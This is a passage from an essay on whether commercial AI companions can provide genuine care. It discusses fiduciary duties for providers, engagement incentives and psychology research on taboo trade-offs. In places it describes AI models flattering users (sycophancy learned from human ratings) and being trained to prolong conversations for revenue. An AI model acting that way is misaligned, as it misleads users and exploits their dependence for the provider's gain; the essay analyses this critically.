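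Danaher also considers a robot that ends up serving its manufacturer. He asks how this would differ from the betrayals and manipulations common among human friends.

Human friends and commercial companions differ in at least two ways. A disloyal friend usually acts alone, whereas a provider can change every copy of a companion with one update. Kind behaviour is also better evidence of concern when nobody has selected it for looking kind. People trust a friend who drives across town at midnight partly because they know the drive is inconvenient for him. If a company has kept whichever replies users found most caring, those replies are weaker evidence of concern. Danaher could answer that he is interested only in a robot's performance. He should then count all of that performance, including what the companion does when the user's payment fails.

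Danaher's more modest fallback position is that friendships of pleasure or utility need no shared inner life. A tennis partner could lie about his job without spoiling the game. American soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb disposal robot called Boomer a funeral with a 21-gun salute, although nobody had marketed it to them as a comrade. Danaher sees nothing wrong with such one-sided attachments as long as people can keep the different kinds of friendship separate in their minds. That is harder when a product is designed to tell its users it loves them.

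### What protects care from an employer

Employers sometimes try to make workers feel what the job requires. For *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied flight attendants at Delta Air Lines, where trainers encouraged them to treat the cabin as their own living room and to imagine reasons to feel sorry for a rude passenger. Hochschild called this emotional labour. Some attendants only acted friendly, while others made themselves feel friendly, which she called deep acting. She feared that people who sell their feelings this way may lose touch with them.

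Zelizer disagrees that such work replaces a real self with a false one. She says it is proper for people to feel different things in different relationships, and that pretending can be a duty, as it may be for a nurse with a dying patient. That is fair, but the nurse pretends for the patient's sake, while the airline wanted passengers to fly with it again.

The flight attendants also resisted. As airlines cut costs and gave each attendant more passengers to serve, some smiled less. When a passenger asked one attendant why she wasn't smiling, she told him to smile first, and then to hold it for fifteen hours. If an AI system feels nothing, it cannot suffer the harm that Hochschild feared. But it also won't tire of acting friendly, so its users lose a sign that something is wrong with how the company runs the service.

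A human carer's own motives limit what an employer can do. A nurse may have been kind long before the hospital hired her, and the hospital cannot remove that kindness when it becomes expensive. A company can train a model to attend to people's needs, and that model might comfort a free user as readily as a paying one. For many purposes, this training is a good substitute for a carer's own motives, but it offers little protection against the company, because the company chose the training and can change it.

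Professional codes offer another protection. The Canadian manual that Zelizer quotes warns psychologists that "dual relationships", such as treating a lawyer who also refers clients to them, can damage the therapy and bring legal penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, parts of which read much like a professional code. But each company writes its own document and can revise it, so these documents are at best a partial substitute for such a code.

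A carer can also refuse her employer's demands. A nurse who thinks her employer is rushing patients can ignore the schedule, complain to a regulator or resign, though resigning is hardest for those who care most. Developers can train a model to do some of this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says Claude should refuse certain requests even from Anthropic. But a model cannot resign, and its developer can train the next version to comply.

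The comparison with nurses makes it plausible that a company can sell something close to good care, but it gives much less reason to expect that care to last if the company's interests change.

### A model on the user's own computer

Some companies publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run them. Suppose the woman whose father has died downloads one of these models and writes instructions that turn it into a companion. She pays only for the electricity. No company can raise the price, read the conversations or change the companion's temperament, and it will answer her at midnight even if she has no coins.

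The argument from norms has almost no force here, since nobody is selling her anything. The argument from interests is weaker but still applies. The company that made the model no longer gains from her dependence on this copy, but it chose how to train the model. If that training made the model good at prolonging conversations, her copy will prolong them too, even though nobody profits. She could switch to another model or retrain this one if she noticed this.

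The argument from motive is unaffected, since it was mostly an objection to AI friends in general. A critic who objects to her private companion as much as to a paid one is probably relying on that argument.

Lange's main complaint about providers was that they could rewrite the companion. No outsider can do that now, but the woman can. If it tells her to stop drinking and she dislikes the advice, she can edit its instructions and ask again. A friend who can never hold out against her lacks something important, even if no company is to blame.

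She also gives up whatever help a responsible provider might have offered. If the model gives her dangerous advice about sleeping pills, no company will see the conversation or send her a corrected version. She has to recognise the mistake herself, and she may be in no state to do so.

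## The view that the problem is a conflict of interest

Supporters of a third position accept that most AI assistants and companions come from companies that want to make money. They argue that a commercial provider may fill a caring role if it owes its users a duty of loyalty, as doctors, lawyers and trustees do to the people they serve.

A surgeon who charges by the operation earns more by recommending surgery than by recommending rest. This gives her a conflict of interest, because she should decide for the patient's good and the money could sway her decision. People ask for professional rules and second opinions to deal with this, but few conclude that surgeons cannot care for their patients. Lawyers call her a fiduciary, someone who has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit.

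Lange (2026) applies this idea to AI assistants and companions in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. He asks what a provider with the power to rewrite companions owes its users, whereas his paper on companions covers what is wrong with that power.

### From power to duty

Lange begins with the provider's control over a system that affects the user's mental health, judgement and time. The user cannot check how the provider uses that control, because she sees neither the training data nor the provider's tests. The longer she uses the system, the more she depends on the provider's good judgement, since she keeps telling the system about herself and adjusting it to suit her.

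A fiduciary has control over someone's welfare and has also undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in that person's interest, and the person reasonably relies on that undertaking. Control alone is not enough, since employers have it over their staff and are not their fiduciaries. Lange thinks a provider gives this undertaking through the design of its product. If its AI companion tells a user every evening that it is there for her, and asks how her sister's operation went, the provider is inviting her to rely on it. He adds that fiduciary law typically enforces such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them.

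A provider would probably contest this step, since shop assistants also ask customers how they are. Lange answers that an undertaking is stronger when the company built the system for support or sensitive advice, when the system invites people to disclose a lot, and when the company designed it for long use. A companion meets all three conditions, while a translation tool used once meets none. He thinks a general-purpose assistant also qualifies after months of use with personal instructions, which is more debatable if the company never offered it as a confidant. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, places such cases on a spectrum from systems that companies market in roles fiduciaries usually fill to systems onto which users project an authority the system never claimed. The case of the women who turned DeepSeek's chatbot into a husband is probably near the second end.

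In Lange's account, a provider that has given the undertaking owes its users four duties. Loyalty forbids it to put its own interests above theirs. Care requires it to use competent judgement, which includes trying to discover harms that users cannot see, such as a slide into delusion over weeks of conversation. Candour requires it to tell users about important facts, including changes to the system before they take effect. Good faith limits the reasons for which it may make those changes.

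The duty of good faith can apply even when the provider has nothing to gain. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant push back more often because the company believes users need this. The company expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. Lange still thinks it acts wrongly, because users never authorised it to remake the assistant around its own view of what is good for them. He compares the company to a trustee who invests competently but picks investments to suit her ideology.

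That example is in tension with the duty of care. If a provider finds that its assistant's flattery is distorting people's view of themselves, it has to act, and the obvious remedy is to make the assistant challenge users more. Whether this counts as preventing harm or imposing an ideal depends on how good the evidence of harm is. Lange would let independent reviewers check the provider's judgement, and would prefer settings that leave the choice to the user.

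### Why engagement counts as a conflict

An assistant may agree with people too readily for reasons unrelated to revenue. Companies train many models on human ratings of their replies, and raters tend to reward agreement. The resulting flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, could appear just as easily in a charity's model. A conflict of interest arises when the provider earns more the longer people stay and also controls the features that keep them there.

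Lange therefore distinguishes between the measurements a provider might use to improve its system. Signals that track real benefit, such as whether a tutoring company's students can later solve similar problems alone, create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to people's interests, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings mislead and keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. Measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue create the clearest conflict, because they connect decisions about users to the company's own gain.

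Lange holds that such a conflict breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody suffers. His example is a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because she decided on the wrong basis. The beneficiary is entitled to a judgement he can rely on, which a lucky result does not provide. Similarly, a user whose AI companion kept her talking to raise the company's revenue could have a complaint even if the conversation did her good.

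Taken literally, this would put almost every company that sells subscriptions in breach. But Lange also says that a loyal provider can run a profitable business, as long as it does not put its own interests above those of its users. The more plausible reading is that a provider breaches its duty when it lets its interest in engagement shape decisions about users, not merely by having that interest. Users then don't have to prove harm, but someone must find out why the company made a particular choice, so Lange wants companies to keep records of their reasons.

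His account also explains why correcting one behaviour leaves the conflict in place. Suppose a provider learns that its assistant praises bad business plans, and retrains it to be franker. Users get better advice, but the managers who approved the correction are still accountable for daily use, and next month they will decide how readily the assistant lets a conversation end. Loyalty governs the conditions under which they decide, so users can learn little about the next model from a good test result for today's.

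Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict of interest if she can. If she cannot, she must neutralise it so that it does not influence her judgement, and if that fails, she must stop the conflicted activity. Lange's proposals mostly aim to neutralise the conflict. They include separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the system's behaviour, and having outsiders review its training.

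Lange doubts that such measures are enough yet. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can change one without changing the other. In a commercial assistant, the company may be training the model towards the same engagement figures that bring in revenue, and Lange thinks it is hard to separate the training from those figures with current methods. If they remain inseparable, he thinks the activity has to stop.

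Lange leaves some doubt about which activity that is. A provider could stop using retention figures to train its models and still sell subscriptions. If it had to stop selling companions altogether, his position would come close to the objection that a product cannot be a friend. The narrower reading fits better with his acceptance of profit. His argument is most persuasive about companies that train for engagement, but outsiders often cannot tell which companies do.

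### Information fiduciaries and shareholders

Before AI companions became common, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a similar duty for internet companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). He starts from the secrets people tell professionals. A lawyer may not use a client's secret against him, although a stranger who learned it might be free to do so. Balkin argued that some online companies hold equally sensitive information and should owe their users comparable duties. He wanted the duties to fit each service and the dependence it encourages, so Facebook would not owe everything a psychotherapist owes. Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) similarly proposes a duty against self-dealing for companies that collect personal data.

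Lange's duty applies to fewer companies than Balkin's but covers more of their conduct. For example, a provider that never disclosed users' conversations could satisfy much of Balkin's duty but still breach Lange's by making an AI companion harder to leave.

The best-known objection comes from two other legal scholars, Khan and Pozen. They point out in *Symposium* that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, since a less addictive site may earn less. Directors who also owed duties to users would therefore have divided loyalties, unlike most doctors and lawyers. Khan and Pozen also think Facebook differs from a doctor because a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook demands data as a condition of using its network. In the full article, *A Skeptical View of Information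 Fiduciaries*, they worry that the fiduciary label would make people complacent about the companies' power and lead them to abandon stronger regulation.

Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the two duties fall on different parties. Directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, while Balkin would place the new duty on the company itself. This is correct but resolves little of the conflict, because the directors still decide what the company does.

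Tuch's more important point is that directors may pursue profit only within the law. He notes that courts in Delaware, where companies such as Facebook incorporate, have held that directors who knowingly make a company break the law are disloyal to it, even if the lawbreaking is profitable. So if the law required a provider to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to make it comply, even if shareholders disliked the cost.

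Directors also have considerable freedom without such a law. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith for the company's benefit, and seldom examine whether another decision would have earned more. Outside corporate takeovers, Tuch identifies only one case in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value. In that 1919 case, Henry Ford had strongly implied to the court that his company made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

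Khan and Pozen also doubt that a company with such strong interests of its own can be a fiduciary. Tuch answers that these interests are often why people need fiduciary protection. The bank Goldman Sachs and the asset manager BlackRock act as fiduciaries for customers, although their directors owe duties to shareholders.

Tuch's argument about corporate law is more convincing than Khan and Pozen's, but it helps Balkin more than Lange, because it works best when the law imposes the duty and Lange says his account is not a regulatory proposal. Directors who voluntarily accepted Lange's duty could probably defend the decision as good for the company in the long run. But corporate law wouldn't require them to accept it, and shareholders might replace them with directors who didn't. Tuch also grants that strict duties could cut off some sources of income, so Khan and Pozen's concern about incentives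 still applies even if their legal argument fails.

Some of their other contrasts apply less well to AI. Marks thinks the proposal failed for platforms because users never entrusted them with a defined task, as a client entrusts a case to a lawyer. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and these roles may require sensitive information. For example, a chatbot that helps someone drink less has to know how much they drink. Marks believes courts could recognise fiduciary duties in such cases without new legislation, though he concedes that the older proposal never took hold in law.

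Khan and Pozen also say that Facebook has little reason to put users first while only advertisers pay it. Many users of AI companions pay for the service themselves, which might seem to remove this conflict of interest.

### An illustration with advertising and a flat fee

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman who talks to a companion app for *t* minutes a day gets a benefit of 60*t* − *t*² units, after allowing for whatever else she could have done with the time. The first minutes help her most. Her benefit peaks at 900 units at 30 minutes. Every extra minute after that reduces it, and at 60 minutes she is no better off than if she had never opened the app.

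Suppose also that the provider can lengthen her conversations with questions and notifications, or shorten them with quotas and dull replies. She decides only whether to keep the app, and she keeps it as long as it doesn't make her worse off overall.

If advertisers pay for each minute of use, the provider gains by pushing the user towards 60 minutes. At that point her benefit has fallen to zero, and she would leave if pushed further.

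Now suppose that she pays a flat fee worth 500 units a day, and that each minute of conversation costs the provider money for computing power. The provider then wants her to talk as little as possible without cancelling. Her benefit, 60*t* − *t*², equals the fee at 10 minutes and again at 50. The provider therefore gains by cutting her use to 10 minutes, which leaves her with no net benefit.

Replacing advertising with a subscription changes the conflict of interest without eliminating it. The user benefits most from 30 minutes a day, but the provider paid by advertisers aims for more and the subscription provider aims for less. Loyalty would require both to aim for 30 minutes. The provider paid by advertisers would then lose half its revenue, whatever the rate per minute. The subscription provider would still collect its whole fee and would pay only for 20 more minutes of computing. If a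 minute of computing costs 5 units, its daily profit would fall from 450 to 350, while the user's gain would rise from zero to 400. A flat fee therefore makes loyalty less expensive for the provider when computing is cheap.

The example leaves out factors that could reverse these incentives. If subscribers renew out of habit or attachment, and long conversations strengthen both, the subscription provider may also want her to talk for longer. Competition could help her, since a rival might offer 30 minutes for the same fee.

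So far the woman has judged her benefit from the companion correctly, and because she is ready to leave, she has not ended up worse off than without the app. She is less protected if she overestimates that benefit. Suppose she believes it is 80*t* − *t*² when it is really 60*t* − *t*². The table shows the result, along with the case in which she underestimates it as 50*t* − *t*². The flat-fee figures are rounded.

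| The benefit she believes she gets | Advertising: daily minutes | Advertising: her real gain | Flat fee: daily minutes | Flat fee: her real gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60*t* − *t*² (correct) | 60 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 80*t* − *t*² (too high) | 80 | −1,600 | 7 | −137 |
| 50*t* − *t*² (too low) | 50 | 500 | 14 | 138 |

When the user overrates the companion, both providers can make her worse off than if she had never used it, and she will still stay. Both gain from this mistake, so they have a reason to encourage it. Underrating the companion protects her, because each provider has to treat her better to keep her. Lange raises the related worry that a system built for engagement may gradually shift people's preferences towards whatever it can most easily satisfy.

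Her mistake also matters when the provider leaves her free to choose, because she would stop at 40 minutes, where she believes her benefit is greatest, and lose 100 units compared with stopping at 30. A satisfaction survey would not reveal the loss, because it would record her mistaken estimate. A loyal provider would have to look for better evidence of her benefit, which involves the duty of care. It would also have to be cautious about overruling her, since it could misjudge her benefit too.

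### What this view concedes

Proponents of the conflict-of-interest view agree with critics of AI friendship that people should not rely on a company's goodwill, and that kind replies do not show that the company's interests match their own. They also accept that a provider should give up an activity whose conflicts it cannot control. Their view does not answer the argument from motive, since a trustee can manage an orphan's money loyally without affection for him, and a loyal provider might likewise serve a lonely user well without being her friend.

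Loyalty also does not fully resolve the conflict between a user's need and the provider's price. It limits how a provider may use its power, but a lawyer can be loyal to her clients and still charge them. The woman whose father has died could reasonably expect warning before her companion stops answering, since Lange asks for notice and transition periods when a provider changes its product. It is harder to say whether loyalty requires the provider to give her free replies that night.

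On this view, as defenders of paid care also hold, payment is compatible with care, a carer may make a profit, and a role can make someone attend to another person's needs whatever she feels. But good treatment is not enough. Danaher would judge a robot friend by its behaviour, whereas Lange would also examine how the company behind it makes decisions. Lange would worry about a nursing home that paid its doctors for every sedative they prescribed, even if every patient so far had needed one.

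## What happens when market terms enter caring relationships

According to the argument from norms, friendship and selling follow contradictory rules. If so, people should object when someone brings a price into a caring relationship, and the care might get worse. Psychologists have mostly tested whether people object. This is separate from the quality of the care, since a user could resent a paywall and still get good support, or happily pay for support that has gotten worse.

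### Why some trade-offs offend people

Fiske and Tetlock define a taboo trade-off as an explicit comparison or transaction that violates people's deep intuitions about the integrity of a relationship. A father who works late instead of eating with his children implicitly trades their company for money, but few people mind unless he makes the trade explicit by putting a price on their company. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a mother who offers to nurse her sick child if he signs a contract to pay her $30 an hour, with interest, when he turns 21. Even if she nursed him very well, she would repudiate her love by asking for the contract.

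How much a trade-off offends should also depend on which relational models it crosses. Fiske and Tetlock give communal sharing the most moral weight, followed by authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. They expect a trade-off to cause more outrage the further it moves down this list. Buying one's way out of a turn in the car pool is tactless, bribing an official is corrupt, and putting a price on something communal is worst of all. Moves up the list offend less, so people may spend money on a birthday present but should not sell one they receive. On this theory, a company that charges by the message for comfort makes the most offensive kind of trade-off if its users regard comfort as communal.

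Cultures differ over what counts as communal. French colonisers used prices so widely that they shocked the Moose people of what is now Burkina Faso. The Moose developed a myth that French parents kept accounts and gave their grown children an itemised bill for their upbringing. Fiske and Tetlock therefore describe their ranking as a general tendency with exceptions. In 1997 they had only pilot data for their predictions about outrage, and larger experiments followed.

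### The hospital administrator

For *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked students from campus political groups what people should be free to buy and sell. Five of the trades were routine, such as buying a house or hiring a cleaner. The other nine included buying votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the students rated these nine 4.48 on average and the routine trades 2.68. Ratings differed greatly by political group. The libertarians, of whom there were only 12, were hardly annoyed by any of the trades, while socialists disliked even some of the routine ones.

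Paying a doctor was one of the routine trades. Liberals minded it more than conservatives did, but routine trades provoked little outrage overall. The low outrage supports the defenders of paid care, because people evidently don't regard every payment for care as taboo.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages health care at a hospital and must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In one version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, only one liver is available, and a six-year-old boy needs it just as badly. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided easily and quickly or with difficulty after long thought.

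When Robert had to weigh Johnny's life against money, readers were most outraged if he thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital's other needs (5.71). They were least outraged if he saved Johnny at once (1.51). If he saved Johnny after long thought, outrage rose to 3.43, even though Johnny got his transplant either way. When Robert instead had to choose between two boys, long thought lowered outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

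Readers seem to have blamed Robert for considering the money at all, which is what Fiske and Tetlock's theory predicts. They may also have sensibly reasoned that a man who hesitates over Johnny might let the next child die. This explanation also fits the theory, according to which people who weigh money against things like a child's life disqualify themselves from certain roles.

A companion app that shows a user's coin balance beside every reply prompts her to weigh comfort against money each time, while an annual subscription does so once a year. Robert's case gives some reason to think the coins would offend her more. But Robert was deciding whether a child would live, and it is hard to know how much outrage people would feel over a bedtime chat.

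Tetlock and colleagues also expected people to feel tainted after merely thinking about a taboo trade-off, and to want to reaffirm their values by doing something virtuous. They call this moral cleansing. Readers of the story about money were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than readers of the story about two boys (4.88 against 4.06). However, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the story about money may instead have convinced people that hospitals needed more resources. Readers also only had to tick a box on a questionnaire, which is much easier than volunteering.

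### A church that outsources prayer

Fiske and Tetlock expected decision-makers to hide taboo trade-offs behind vague appeals to shared values. In *From the Commercial to the Communal*, McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) tested whether such appeals work when an organisation makes them.

The researchers first showed that the same commercial behaviour offends people more in some organisations than in others. They asked 32 undergraduates to rate the acceptability of marketing plans for either a church or a credit union, a bank owned by its members. On a seven-point scale, hiring consultants to rebrand the organisation scored 5.53 for the credit union and 3.47 for the church, while free child care scored about the same for both. The students therefore had no general dislike of marketing, or of churches that try to attract members. In a follow-up with 53 students, those who read that a church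 might rebrand were more bothered than those who read that it might offer child care (4.21 against 2.21), and less willing to join it.

The next study used a real practice. Catholics can ask a priest to dedicate a Mass to someone who is ill or has died, and they customarily donate about $20. Some American churches received more requests than their priests could handle, so they sent the extra requests to priests in rural India along with part of the donation. McGraw and colleagues described this to 101 undergraduates and gave each of them one of three accounts of it:

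- A communal justification explained that everyone is part of God's community and that God does not mind who says the Mass.
- A market justification called the practice a simple matter of matching supply with demand, which would maximise both prayers and revenue.
- A third version described the practice without justifying it.

The communal justification reduced the students' distress. On a scale from 1 to 7, mean distress was 2.81 with the communal justification, 3.78 with the market justification and 4.00 with none. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, which suggests that the students already thought of outsourcing as commercial and learned nothing new from the talk of supply and demand. Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, the average student who read no justification was neutral rather than outraged.

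McGraw and colleagues worried that students might claim to be upset because they thought they ought to be, so they also asked them, in what looked like an unrelated survey, how much they liked various products. Students who had read the market justification or no justification rated cleaning products, such as soap and toothpaste, 0.83 points higher than products such as juice and batteries. The gap was 0.35 points among students who had read the communal justification. McGraw and colleagues took the larger gap as a sign of real moral distress, on the theory that people who feel morally dirty want to wash.

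That evidence is weak because the difference only just reached statistical significance, after the researchers had pooled two of the three groups. Grens reports in *Replication Gone Wrong* that independent researchers could not reproduce a related 2008 finding by the psychologist Simone Schnall, which linked cleanliness to less severe moral judgments. Schnall was testing a different effect, so the failure does not refute the result about soap, but it is a reason not to rely on that result. The students' direct answers about the church are better evidence of what they felt.

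### Drug companies and software companies

McGraw and colleagues then studied drug companies, which, unlike churches, plainly exist to make a profit. They asked 40 undergraduates whether a communal or market focus was more appropriate for a company's business plan. For a drug company, 85% chose the communal focus, compared with only 20% for a software company.

It matters a great deal whether an AI companion seems more like software or medicine. Fiske and Tetlock expect people to settle new cases like this by analogy with familiar ones. A companion is software made by a software company, and users subscribe to it much as they might to a photo editor. But its provider may advertise it as a remedy for loneliness, which sounds more like medicine. A provider that sells the product as care but prices it like software invites people to judge it by the stricter standard they apply to medicine.

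The contrast is probably less sharp than those percentages suggest, since they come from only 40 students. When McGraw and colleagues surveyed 1,975 adults, 86% thought that need should determine the price of medication, and 56% thought the same about software. The gap is still large, but if most people think even software companies should consider need, users could object to a companion's pricing even if the companion doesn't resemble a medicine.

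Another of their studies suggests that a product's purpose matters more than the industry that makes it. Of 81 students, 62% thought that a drug company should price a cholesterol drug according to patients' needs and means, but only 28% thought so for an anti-wrinkle drug. By this standard, one companion app could fall into both categories, depending on why someone uses it. Someone who chats with a fictional pirate for amusement is like the buyer of the anti-wrinkle drug, while the woman whose father has just died is more like the cholesterol patient, although she pays the same price for the app. McGraw and colleagues did not ask about AI, so this comparison is only an inference from how people judge drug pricing.

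They also asked 89 undergraduates about specific pricing methods. Under value-based pricing, a company charges according to how much customers value the product rather than what it costs to make. The students found this more acceptable for a software company (4.87) than for a drug company (3.86). They rated a discount for people on low incomes as more acceptable for drugs (5.91) than for software (5.26), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

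In a follow-up, 863 adults (median age 56) read that a drug company was considering one of these two policies. Those who read about value-based pricing were much more bothered than those who read about the discount (4.97 against 2.65). They also said they would be more likely to complain to friends or family about the company (5.23 against 3.05) and to ask their doctor for a generic drug (3.98 against 2.26). They were somewhat more willing to join a letter-writing campaign for more competition (4.56 against 3.77).

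This is the strongest result in the paper, because the sample was large, the participants were not students and the differences were big. But the two policies differ in price as well as in the norms behind them. One raises prices as high as customers will pay, while the other lowers them for poor patients, so anyone who just wants cheap medicine would give the same answers. The comparison with software in the smaller study partly addresses this problem, since people also like cheap software.

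Value-based pricing would be especially awkward for an AI companion. The company could charge the most to the users who value the companion most, and those are likely to be the people who are most attached to it or have nobody else to talk to.

### When caring language works

In the remaining studies, McGraw and colleagues looked at when communal language makes people more willing to accept a commercial decision. In most of these studies, a company had lost money developing one product and wanted to raise the price of another. It justified the increase either in communal terms, as paying for research that benefits everyone, or in market terms, as protecting its profits. The table gives people's mean distress on the seven-point scale.

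| What people judged | Communal justification | Market justification |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced prayer, while remembering an easy number | 3.08 | 3.69 |
| Outsourced prayer, while remembering a hard number | 2.63 | 4.13 |
| A higher price for a drug | 4.61 | 5.56 |
| A higher price for software | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| A higher price for a cholesterol drug | 3.47 | 4.53 |
| A higher price for an anti-wrinkle drug | 2.95 | 3.00 |
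| A higher price for a drug, after an unrelated task | 4.97 | 5.86 |
| A higher price for a drug, after planning to persuade a friend | 5.29 | 5.21 |

Justifying a higher price in caring, communal language helped the drug company but not the software company. With this justification, people were about as distressed by the higher drug price as by the higher software price. Within the drug industry, this justification helped only when the drug met a serious need.

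The rows about prayer come from a study of 193 undergraduates. Before reading about the church, some memorised eight different digits and others memorised one digit repeated eight times. The harder task left students less attention for the story, and the justification they read had a greater effect on them. McGraw and colleagues think people accept a justification by default and need some effort to question it.

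The last two rows come from 158 adults who first did what looked like a separate exercise. Some planned how to persuade a busy friend to give up most of a weekend to help with a work task, and the others planned how to avoid disturbing a friend who was working. The persuasion exercise did not mention companies, but it removed the whole benefit of the communal justification. It made the caring explanation slightly more distressing and the frank explanation about profit less distressing. McGraw and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking about motives give a company some credit for admitting that it wants to make money.

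Both results need to be replicated. For the memory study, McGraw and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, where the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the harder task had no effect on how people respond to justifications. But their test statistic (*F* = 4.1) corresponds to about 0.04. The persuasion result is about equally close to the usual threshold of 0.05. McGraw and colleagues also concede that their findings may depend on the justifications they wrote. One of the market justifications included the phrase "record-breaking profits that benefit investors", which few real companies would offer as a reason for charging patients more.

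If the results hold up, they make the dilemma of salience worse for a provider. Caring language would work best on users too busy or distracted to think about the provider's motives, and an honest reminder of those motives might cancel its effect. In a pilot study of 106 people, those who attended religious services at least occasionally found the communal justification for outsourced prayer more reassuring than those who rarely or never went. Users who are attached to their AI companion may likewise be easier to reassure about a price rise than new users. The provider would then have the most room to raise prices for the people who would find it hardest to leave.

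Other research on taboo trade-offs shows the same pattern. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) concludes that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone has redescribed it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Their objections are real, but it is quite easy to talk people out of them. This counts against the view that care and commerce are inherently incompatible, since a few sentences could not reconcile them if they were. But this is little comfort to users, because a company can talk people out of a justified objection as easily as an unjustified one.

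### Charging after a show of kindness

Most of these people were judging organisations they had never dealt with. A company that has already treated its customers warmly may have more to lose. McGraw and colleagues cite 2004 work by the marketing scholar Pankaj Aggarwal, who found that people can come to expect communal behaviour from a bank that has shown it before. When such a company reverts to market pricing, for instance by charging for a simple request, its customers become distressed.

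Kaustubh made a similar complaint about a companion whose affection gave way to requests for money. An app that charged him the same amount from the start and showed no affection would probably have annoyed him less. A bank customer who pays a fee for a simple request still gets an answer, though, so Aggarwal's finding is more about how people feel about a company than how well it helps them.

Mixed motives can also make a company look worse than openly selfish ones. The psychologists George Newman and Daylian Cain reported in 2014 that people judge someone who acts from both altruistic and commercial motives as less ethical than someone who acts from purely selfish ones. They called this the tainted altruism effect. In *The tainted altruism effect* (2022), Alcala, Johnson and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments with 501 people chosen to be fairly representative of the US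 population. They registered their plans in advance, and their results closely matched the original findings.

That makes tainted altruism one of the better-supported findings in this area. It suggests that the public may judge a company that sells friendship more harshly than one that sells games, even if both make the same profit. But this judgment can be unfair. Someone who raises money for a hospital and takes a cut has still helped the hospital, so its patients would have good reason to prefer him to someone who sells soft drinks for profit.

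### Whether payment makes people help less

In *Effort for Payment*, Heyman and Ariely (2004) build on Fiske's theory to distinguish monetary markets, where people work harder when they earn more, from social markets, where they help for other reasons and the size of any reward hardly matters. This would explain why people sometimes put in more effort for nothing than for low pay. For example, a neighbour might gladly help carry a sofa upstairs but feel insulted by an offer of fifty cents.

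Heyman and Ariely reported three experiments in support of this account. They also concluded that mixed markets, which have both social and monetary features, work more like monetary ones. If that is right, mentioning money to a willing helper could lead her to treat her help as paid work, and she might then decide that it does not pay enough. Such an effect would be fairly direct evidence that market terms can make care worse.

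Nobody can now check the original data, because Ariely looked for them and could not find them. In 2021 the journal that had published the article issued an *Expression of Concern* by Bauer and Ariely, citing uncertainty about the statistical tests and how the results had been analysed. According to Retraction Watch, the article had partly failed a statistical check by a group trying to reproduce findings in the field. Francis (2023), a psychologist at Purdue University, later tried to reconstruct the data from the published graphs. He concluded that the reported inferences "might be valid", but to match the published statistics he had to assume unusual group sizes, ranging from 36 to 136 people in the first experiment.

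Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash*, ran two preregistered replications of Heyman and Ariely's first experiment, with 3,302 online participants in total. As Heyman and Ariely had claimed, the value of a reward mattered more when it was cash than when it was goods. But more valuable goods also led people to expect more help, so what Heyman and Ariely had presented as two separate markets now looks more like a difference of degree. FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, an entry in a register of replications, records the outcome as mixed and lists no replication of the other two experiments.

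Researchers have also challenged the broader idea that pay spoils work people would enjoy anyway. The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* describes a study in which the economists Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce asked people to taste and evaluate cookies. Those who received money did the job no worse. But when the researchers unexpectedly stopped paying, people retaliated by writing poorer evaluations. Tasting cookies is much more pleasant than most nursing, so the result may not apply to carers. Still, it suggests that cutting a carer's pay could do more harm than paying her in the first place.

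All of this research is about the motives of the person who does the work, so it applies to nurses and nannies much better than to AI companions. If payment changes anyone's behaviour in a conversation with a companion, it is more likely to be the user's or the provider's than the AI's.

### Fines at day-care centres

Parents at day-care centres in Israel sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. In a well-known field study, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini introduced a fine for late parents. More parents then came late, and lateness did not fall again when the researchers removed the fine.

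The study took place at 11 daycare centres in Haifa over 20 weeks, according to a summary in Zviran's *Monetary Fine Encourage Parents to Pick Their Child Late from Daycare*. In a 1998 draft, Gneezy and Rustichini say they only counted late parents for the first four weeks, then fined them for the next twelve. The study has a big advantage over the stories about Robert and the outsourced prayers because the researchers observed what parents did, not what they said they would do.

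The usual explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that the fine worked as a price and turned the teacher's extra care into a commodity. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping her waiting could now treat the extra time as something they had bought. In Fiske's terms, they had moved from a communal or cooperative relationship to market pricing. They did not move back when the extra time became free again.

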